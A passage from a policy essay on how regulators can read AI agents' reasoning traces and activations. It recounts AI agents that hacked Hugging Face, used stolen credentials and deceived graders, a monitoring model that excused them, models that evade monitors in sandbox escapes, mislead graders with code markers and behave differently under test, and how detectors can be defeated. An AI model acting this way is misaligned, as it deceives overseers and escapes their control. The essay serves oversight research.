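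Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM. Sol's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

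Sol's leniency towards the attacking agents was a more worrying problem. In one incident, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and labelled it harmless. The Sol agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

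The researchers found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they said they might not have noticed if it had. They also thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. The report doesn't mention a second reader from a different developer, which would have been a useful check because it would be less likely to share Sol's blind spots.

HPIM accounted for about 95% of the agents, but the researchers could not use it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either. A pure equal-access rule would not have helped, because it would have given the investigators only the access that staff had. The EU's implementing regulation avoids this problem by letting the Commission ask for more than employees have. METR's proposals for future investigations include being able to run every model involved, according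 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The argument over the terms

Wijk and colleagues wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation". OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was under way, and brought the researchers back when their data turned out to be incomplete.

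Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". They point out that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, starting in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. The agreed period for the investigation began about a month later, so the investigators could not examine how OpenAI had handled that warning.

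Other critics argued that a report isn't independent if its subject can edit it, and that METR has a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose permission it will need next time. METR's researchers partly concede the second point. They wrote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

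OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI published its 37-page report on the same day that the researchers' 91-page report came out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI says it hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

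OpenAI set a good precedent by opening raw traces to outsiders within weeks of an incident, which will make it harder for other developers to call such access impractical. The terms are a poor precedent, however, because OpenAI chose the dates, had a say in the questions, could edit the answers and could refuse to repeat the exercise. The National Transportation Safety Board also depended on Tesla to read the Williston car's data, but Tesla did not get to edit the board's report. A law could require the access that OpenAI gave while leaving the questions and the final text to the investigator.

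### Raw, summarized and encrypted traces

Wijk and colleagues read raw traces, but most readers of their report see a mix of quotations and paraphrases. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others in curly brackets. Angle brackets within a paraphrase mark the parts they weren't sure they had understood.

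Even a careful paraphrase loses information. When one agent found the board, its raw trace read "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The paraphrase of another agent's reaction to the same discovery begins with the label "[Excitement]". The researchers neither quoted nor paraphrased one passage because they were too unsure of its meaning and did not want to seem more precise than they were. Outside readers therefore can't try to interpret it.

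Retelling can change the meaning further. The news site Common Dreams reported that a Guardian article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI described agents that "took steps to hide their behavior" from OpenAI's human workers. But the words it quoted from Arnold and Llerena are about hiding the cheating from the automated scoring system. Wijk and colleagues found plenty of reasoning about fooling that system and other automated checks, but only rare and weak signs of trying to evade people. The difference matters because an agent that hides from people is much more dangerous than one that cheats on a test.

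Suppose the fictional bank's agent had written this raw trace before it lifted the fraud hold:

`no call on file. K2 needs call. customer upset, want resolve. put K2, proceed`

A summary might read, "I reviewed the confirmation requirements and resolved the customer's payment issue." Each part of that sentence is defensible, but it leaves out that the agent knew there had been no telephone call. An encrypted copy of the trace would look like random characters, but it would be far more useful to a regulator than the summary because whoever has the key can recover every word. A regulator should therefore ask a developer to decrypt a stored trace before accepting a summary. If only the summary survives, the regulator can ask which model wrote it and under what instructions, but nobody can recover what it left out.

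A raw trace can also be hard to follow, even when every word is ordinary English. One of OpenAI's agents wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." To understand this, a reader has to know that agents on the board were asking other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing, and that this agent had promised to comply. The researchers could work this out because they had the messages as well as the trace.

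### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model can write a sensible argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a claim that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases, and those of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%.

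An investigator who relied on the traces alone would have missed the real reason for most of these answers. But a model can easily use a hint like this without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, repeated this kind of test with harder tasks, in which the model had to work through several steps to misbehave. The models then exposed their reasoning, and could learn to obscure it only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

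Traces also help catch misconduct that isn't obvious from an action log. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model that saw only its actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that could also read its reasoning caught 95%. The researchers then penalized the first model during training whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

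Investigators can therefore ask a developer whether it trained the model on the content of its traces. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid this. They also searched the transcripts for agents planning to disguise their reasoning from the scoring system and found none, although the agents expected that system to read their transcripts. This is some evidence that the agents reasoned candidly in their traces, but it relies on a search by Sol.

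In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and many co-authors describe the ability to read traces as useful but possibly fragile. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and ask developers to consider how their decisions could make traces less informative.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that reasoning traces can be important evidence of agents' motives. Jackson and Ford describe the attack as an attempt to get the answers to the exercises, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked. An action log might not show which explanation is right, because an agent could download the same private data for either reason. The traces suggest that the scoring system was the more common main motive. Sol examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed an interest in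 the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scoring system to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and the solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The conclusion about motive therefore depends on how a model that took part interpreted traces that may not be fully faithful. The conclusion is plausible, because many of the agents already considered their exercises impossible, which would make solutions less useful to them, but it is much less certain than the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack.

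### The AI Security Institute's findings

Most experiments on faithfulness used models that are now more than a year old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested newer ones and published its results on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

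One test measured how much models can work out without writing anything down, using mathematics problems rated by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

This weakens the reassurance from Emmons and colleagues' experiment, which applies only when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing, it may also be able to plan some kinds of misconduct that way. Mathematical skill doesn't prove that a model is good at scheming, but an investigator can no longer assume that a short, innocuous trace records nearly all of the model's reasoning.

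AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep the content out when a trace ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they leave things out on their own. For investigators, the results suggest that a long trace is harder for a model to sanitize than a short one.

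In a third experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

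These results are a reason to record reasoning as well as actions, although reading both does not guarantee that bad behavior will be caught. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored, 凤凰网 reports. A regulator would then have to judge how well a model's good behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour elsewhere. The raw reasoning may show that the model suspected it was being monitored, but a summary might leave this out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more than ever because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. AISI still considers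 monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### Testing a trace against other evidence

A trace is good evidence of what a model wrote and weaker evidence of why it acted. An investigator should treat it somewhat like a witness statement and check it against other records. If the bank agent wrote in its trace that the customer had confirmed by telephone, the telephone system's log should show a call. If there was no call, the investigator can check whether something in the prompt led the agent to write that there was.

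With working access, the investigator can also make the kind of comparison Chen and colleagues used. The investigator could rerun the logged conversation 100 times as it was, then 100 times with every mention of a confirmation removed. Many runs are needed because a model's output varies. If the agent lifted the hold 95 times in the first set and 10 times in the second, the mention of a confirmation clearly mattered. If it did so 95 times in both, the confirmation was probably not the real reason, even if it appeared as the reason in the trace.

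The bank's regulator could do this because the bank runs an open-weight model. Wijk and colleagues could not do it for HPIM, so they could describe what its agents wrote about their motives but not test whether those motives made a difference. Rerunning a model shows which parts of the input changed the outcome, but not what the model computed in between. To find that out, an investigator has to examine the model's activations.

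## Reading a model's internal activity

The computer overwrites a model's activations soon after using them, so they are usually gone by the time an investigator wants them. The investigator first has to recreate them by running the model again, and then needs a tool to interpret the numbers.

### Storing and recomputing activations

Take an illustrative model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which means that each layer produces a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. If each number takes up 2 bytes, the activations for one token need:

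80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB

A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so the activations need more than 300,000 times as much space as the text. The activations for a million-token transcript would take up 1.3 TB. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack averaged a million tokens each, their activations would fill about 1,700 TB. These figures include only the main list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The intermediate numbers inside the layers would add several times more. Henry, who builds tools for reading activations, thinks it isn't feasible to keep everything a model computes (*Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026).

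Storing a single layer would be more manageable, at about 16 GB per million tokens, and some of the most useful tools read only one layer.

Alternatively, the investigator can feed the stored tokens, including the ones the model wrote, back into the same version of the model and save the recomputed activations. The model generates no new tokens in this process, so the random seed and temperature don't matter. But no token can be missing, because the activations for each one depend on all the tokens before it. If the developer kept only a summary of a reasoning trace, nobody can accurately recompute the activations from the trace onwards.

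Rounding differences from recomputing are usually harmless, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case where such differences may have mattered. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. In their own setup, the model almost always gave an even number. The result depended on small details of the prompt and of how the computer did the arithmetic, and they apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API. An investigator with only the API might have concluded that the behaviour never happened.

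The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not recompute anything for HPIM, the deactivated main model. Henry searched their report and found neither the word "activation" nor the word "interpretability".

### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to read activations would be to work out what each number stands for. Early attempts at this went badly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron (a single unit of the network) in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

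A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these combinations. Its input is one activation, *x*. Its output is a list of feature strengths, *f*, in which each feature should correspond to one concept and most strengths should be zero. In a common version, the SAE encodes the activation, reconstructs it from the features, and adjusts itself to reduce a loss:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

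x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The SAE learns the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ during training. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction x̂. The second part penalizes the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

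Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3.0, 1.0). The SAE gives a "fraud" feature a strength of 2.9 and a "telephone" feature a strength of 0.8. If the fraud feature adds its strength only to the first number and the telephone feature only to the second, the reconstruction is (2.9, 0.8). The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (2.9 + 0.8) = 0.037, so the loss is 0.05 + 0.037 = 0.087.

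Someone has to name the SAE's features, such as "fraud" and "telephone", by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly and describing what they have in common. Since an SAE can have millions of features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source program that uses language models to write and score the descriptions. Without these descriptions, an SAE would be about as useful to a regulator as the fictional bank's log without its list of field codes.

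A low reconstruction error shows that the features preserve most of the information in the activation, but the labels may still be wrong, and the features may not be the ones an investigator needs. An experiment at Anthropic illustrates the second problem. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. The training partly used documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

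In earlier research, AI agents uncovered this hidden motive using an SAE whose training data included the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on other data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an SAE trained only on generic text, it did not reliably help. The agents found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive they were looking for, the idea that reward models have known biases.

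A regulator that trained its own SAE could easily have the same problem. It might have the model's weights but not the training data, and its SAE could then miss a concept that was rare in ordinary text but central to the case. An SAE the developer trained on its own data might be better, though the regulator would have to find out what that data contained.

SAEs do have one advantage over tools that write free text. The calculation from activation to features is short and simple, which leaves less room for adding something that wasn't in the activation.

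### Circuit tracing

An SAE can show that a model was representing both fraud and a telephone call, but not whether one led to the other. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2025, is intended to identify the steps between them. Given a prompt, the model's response and a set of features for the layers involved, the software estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the response. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and their contributions as arrows.

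Researchers can test a graph by intervening in the model. If the graph indicates that a feature caused the answer, suppressing that feature should change the answer. This is a stronger test than reconstruction error, because a feature can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does.

In one of the best-known results, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and traced how it wrote the second. They found that the model's internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it had written any of the second line.

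Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method on a problem closer to an investigator's. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum whose answer was 491, using a programming tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool. It drew on both answers when it replied, but its own had more influence. A log would have shown the mismatch between 492 and 491, and the graph helped explain it.

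The method has been less successful on arbitrary prompts. When Anthropic's researchers introduced it, they reported that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The graph also omits any concept that the method's features don't capture.

The files can be large too. An SAE with a million features for one layer of the illustrative model would contain about 16 billion numbers, or 33 GB. Tracing all 80 layers with SAEs of that size would take 2.6 TB, about twice the size of the activations for the million-token transcript. Outsiders can do smaller versions of this work. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood, which is a sensible way to check a new tool.

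### Translating activations into text

A third approach is to train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. Researchers have developed two main kinds of translator.

The first kind takes one or more activations and a question, such as "What is the model's goal?", and answers the question. *LatentQA* trained a model on activations paired with questions and answers. Researchers typically put the relevant facts in the original model's instructions so that they know the right answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on more varied tasks and found that this made them more accurate on unfamiliar ones. In their main example, a model had learned to play Taboo, a game in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the model's goal and the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations.

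The second kind, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor do this accurately. With *h* as the original activation and *ĥ* as the reconstruction, the two copies learn to reduce:

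loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report fidelity as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A translator whose text was no better than always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text still leaves out a substantial part of each activation.

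The loss does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their scores went up. The researchers now first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gives the verbalizer a readable style to start from. They also tested for hidden codes by shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

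The main stage of training for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. Those 576 chip-hours would cost about $1,700 at an assumed price of $3 each. This figure excludes the first stage and any failed attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training may take a prohibitive amount of time and computing power for the largest models.

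Using a translator also takes a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating a single layer of a million-token transcript would produce 500 million tokens of description. The researchers find it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An investigator would have to use the logs and reasoning traces to choose which moments to translate.

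### What translators have found

Translators have produced some of the strongest evidence so far that activations can reveal things a model doesn't write down. While auditing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a training transcript in which the task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its code. Its written output did not explain why, but the translated activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

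In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written in English. The idea that the user was really a Russian speaker kept recurring in translations of the model's internal activity from long before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

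Translators also did better than SAEs on the model with the hidden motive. Agents using a translator could find the motive without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The translator was trained only on generic text, but it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have retained some of that model's knowledge.

The researchers also measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognize that it was taking a test. They translated 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions indicated a test. On seven of 16 sets of tests, they flagged more than 5% of responses even though the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, they flagged 4% of transcripts of real programming work, and both of those conversations were about designing tests.

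### When translators miss or invent things

The same measurement shows that a translator can miss something obvious. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, its suspicion that it was being tested appeared more often in its written responses than in the translations. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even translations of tokens next to the written suspicion often omitted it.

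The choice of layer matters too. The translator that revealed the hidden motive read a layer just before the middle of the model. Output from translators trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through included individual preferences, such as a liking for chocolate, but never mentioned reward models. An investigator who received only a translator for the later layer would have seen these preferences without learning the motive behind them.

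Invented content is the more serious problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one translator's output wrongly listed the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a source the text referred to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translators produce false statements like this at a substantial rate, and that more training doesn't reduce it. The false statements were usually related to the text's subject, and broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

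These findings come from statements about the text the model was reading, because a researcher can check those against the text. Statements about what the model "believed" matter most to an investigator, but nobody can check them this way, so their error rate is unknown.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the fidelity score can't show whether a description is right about what an activation does, because a wrong description can still contain enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, "the house with the oak tree" might lead a visitor to the right house even if the tree is a beech. Šekrst and Geld compare this to the problem with reasoning traces, where readers mistake text that accompanies a process for a report on it.

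They are right about the score, which makes tests that intervene in the model especially important. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the translation of Opus 4.6's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" and edited it to describe a mouse. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This would be hard to explain if the translation were unrelated to the plan. But the edit worked cleanly only about half the time, and some of the other endings made little sense.

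A translator may also be guessing. An activation contains a lot of information about the nearby text, so a translator could reconstruct that text and answer from it, without using any information about the model's own processing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason question-answering translators are hard to evaluate. A question can make the problem worse by suggesting an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own versions, simply rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the translators gave confident but made-up answers.

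*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that rules out this kind of guessing in at least one case. Three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, processed the same text. The translator produced a different answer for each version, so the differences must have come from the activations.

Researchers are also trying to reduce invented content during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had the translator account for the range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single one. On three families of open models, this slowed the growth of invented content but did not eliminate such content, and the descriptions remained as useful.

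### Simpler tools

Some methods need little or no training, which would make them attractive to a regulator with a model's weights and a small budget. In November 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too soon. Cammarata, of Goodfire, now thinks design problems in early image models caused much of the confusion about neurons. He reports that after ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer of one such model are easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models often have short descriptions and behave predictably.

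Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Henry points out that Goodfire's evidence on the largest models comes from what Goodfire calls "preliminary audits". Goodfire's diagram of a trillion-parameter model covers only a hand-picked part of the model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. In open-weight models, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been trained into a model. In another experiment, most methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. This would matter to a regulator if a developer claimed to have deleted knowledge from a model.

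Another simple tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates how the activations at one layer tend to affect the model's output and uses this to list the concepts present at that layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that discards parts of the calculation that mostly add noise. This version more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although the update presents the work as preliminary.

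Researchers can also look for a single concept by comparing activations from two prompts that differ only in that concept. Henry describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it but had said in more than 80 that it suspected a test. The researchers found activation patterns that seemed to represent this suspicion. When they suppressed these patterns, misbehaviour rose to 8% or 9% for some of them, while random changes to the activations had no such effect. The score of zero therefore partly reflected the model's awareness of the test, though Anthropic thought recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

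A developer under investigation may be able to defeat a detector for a single concept. In one experiment that Henry cites, researchers reduced a detector's catch rate to zero, but only with access to the detector or control over the model's training. A developer has both, so a regulator should keep some of its detectors secret.

### What the laboratories rely on

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full explanation of how its models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be practical. Tools of this kind underlie monitors that Anthropic already runs on its products, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to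 be a primary line of defence.

One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate its own models' misconduct, including attacks on real computer systems, and explain the causes publicly, so the company already uses interpretability tools for the kind of work a regulator would want them for.

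Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how the team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. The team had already published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. It also wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. The Hugging Face attack involved this kind of behaviour.

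### Whether a tool works on another model

An SAE or translator made for one model is little use on an unrelated one. The second model may have a different width, and even if the widths match, the same list of numbers will mean something different in each.

Tools transfer better between versions of the same model. This matters because a company like the fictional bank may adapt an open-weight model to its own needs, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that training a new translator for each adapted copy would cost more than the audit. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing translators to lightly adapted copies of the original models. The fidelity score fell noticeably only for the largest model. They also recovered the secret Taboo word from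 most of the copies by translating the difference between each copy's activations and the original's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions of Claude but did not study it carefully, so it may not extend to a major new release. A regulator can check by measuring the fidelity score on that release, which requires the reconstructor as well as the verbalizer.

### Which tools exist and which someone would have to make

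For open-weight models, much of what a regulator needs is already public. Anthropic has released the training code for its translators and finished translators for several popular open models. The improved Jacobian lens and the program for labelling SAE features are also available. Neurons come with the weights, but someone still has to describe them.

The tools that matter for closed models are inside the laboratories. Anthropic has built translators for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the ones it released are for other companies' open models. Even if it released the Claude translators, outsiders couldn't use them without Claude's activations.

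A developer could hand over an SAE and its labels without much risk, because they are of little use without the model's activations. Handing over a translator would be far riskier. The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model with some further training, and the reconstructor contains a large part of another copy, so giving them away would be much like giving away the weights. The regulator's experts could more reasonably use the translator on the developer's premises. They would also need to know which layer it reads, what prompt it expects and how to scale the activations before inserting them, since the wrong scale can spoil the output.

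If a developer has no suitable tool, someone has to build one, and that counts as creating new evidence rather than translating a record. Any regulator could afford to build one for a model the size of Gemma-3-27B. For a leading closed model, the regulator would need the weights, a great deal of computing power and people who have built such tools before, most of whom work for the companies it regulates.

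The bank's regulator is in a better position, because the bank runs an open-weight model. If a public translator exists for that model, the regulator could recompute the activations for the whole conversation and translate the 22 tokens of the log entry, which would produce about 11,000 tokens of descriptions to read. If a sentence in the descriptions around K2 indicated that no telephone call had taken place, the regulator should not rely on that sentence alone. But if the same point recurred across several tokens, and the telephone system had no record of a call, the regulator would have good reason to ask the bank why its agent wrote K2.

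## The argument for a duty to decode and the objections to it

Before asking the bank about K2, the regulator would want to know whether the bank has to answer. Existing AI laws mostly leave that unclear, so a legislature would have to decide whether to impose a duty to decode. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Regulators can't oversee AI systems properly without records they can understand.
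2. Outsiders can't understand some of those records without the developer's help.
3. Developers don't reliably give that help voluntarily.
4. The benefits of requiring it can exceed the costs to the developer and to others.

The word "can" in the fourth premise matters because handing over a list of field codes is far less burdensome than handing over a copy of a model's weights. The argument may therefore justify requiring some kinds of help and not others.

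### Testing outcomes instead of reading records

A regulator could ignore the records and measure what the system does. It could, for example, test whether a lending agent discriminates against women by submitting thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. This test requires no codes or weights, and probably gives better evidence of a pattern across many decisions than anything in the agent's log.

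The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, accepted a similar approach for individual decisions in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the court held that this is a right to an explanation. It suggested that telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company could work that out by testing, without disclosing its algorithm.

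But the same case shows why records matter. According to the Austrian court, Dun & Bradstreet sent the customer a score that indicated very good credit, while the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. Testing the method behind the good score would not have explained the refusal.

Tests also tend to miss rare failures. Suppose the fictional bank's agent wrongly lifts a fraud hold in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 test conversations contain no such failure is:

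(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

The regulator would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. Even then, it would not know whether the agent lifted a particular customer's hold on a particular day.

A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only while the test was running. Outside researchers first noticed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads, which is an argument for better tests. Language models are harder to catch this way because they can detect many subtle signs of a test. Anthropic had to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to learn how much the model's perfect score depended on its suspicion that it was being tested.

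The first premise is therefore strong when a regulator wants to explain particular incidents, find rare ones or check whether a good test result is meaningful. It is weaker when the regulator wants to detect statistical patterns, which may not require reading the records.

### Managing without the developer

Outsiders have read many records without permission. Piccinelli and Gubian decoded most of the Costa Concordia's door messages, and a hacker recovered the Autopilot data that Tesla had failed to produce. EU law allows some of this work. Söderlund notes that the Trade Secrets Directive lists reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret.

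Reverse engineering is least reliable for unusual entries, which are often the ones under investigation. An outsider with thousands of the bank's log entries and its telephone records might notice that K2 nearly always follows a call from the customer, and guess that it means "customer confirmed by telephone". If an entry then shows K2 with no call, either the agent recorded something false or K2 has a broader meaning, such as "customer confirmed by any means". The bank's list of codes would settle this. If the record is encrypted, an outsider can't decode it without the key.

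Independent research on open-weight models has produced many of the methods for reading activations, and it lets the bank's regulator do much of its work alone. But a tool trained on Gemma's activations can't be used to read Claude's. Open models are a reason to limit the duty, not to abandon it. If OpenAI has already published a model's format, the law shouldn't make the bank document it again.

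The second premise also assumes that the developer's help would be enough to decode the records. That is true of K2, but nobody can fully translate a model's activations, and a law can't compel a company to supply knowledge it doesn't have. The argument therefore covers only records that the developer can read or could make readable at a reasonable cost.

### Relying on voluntary help

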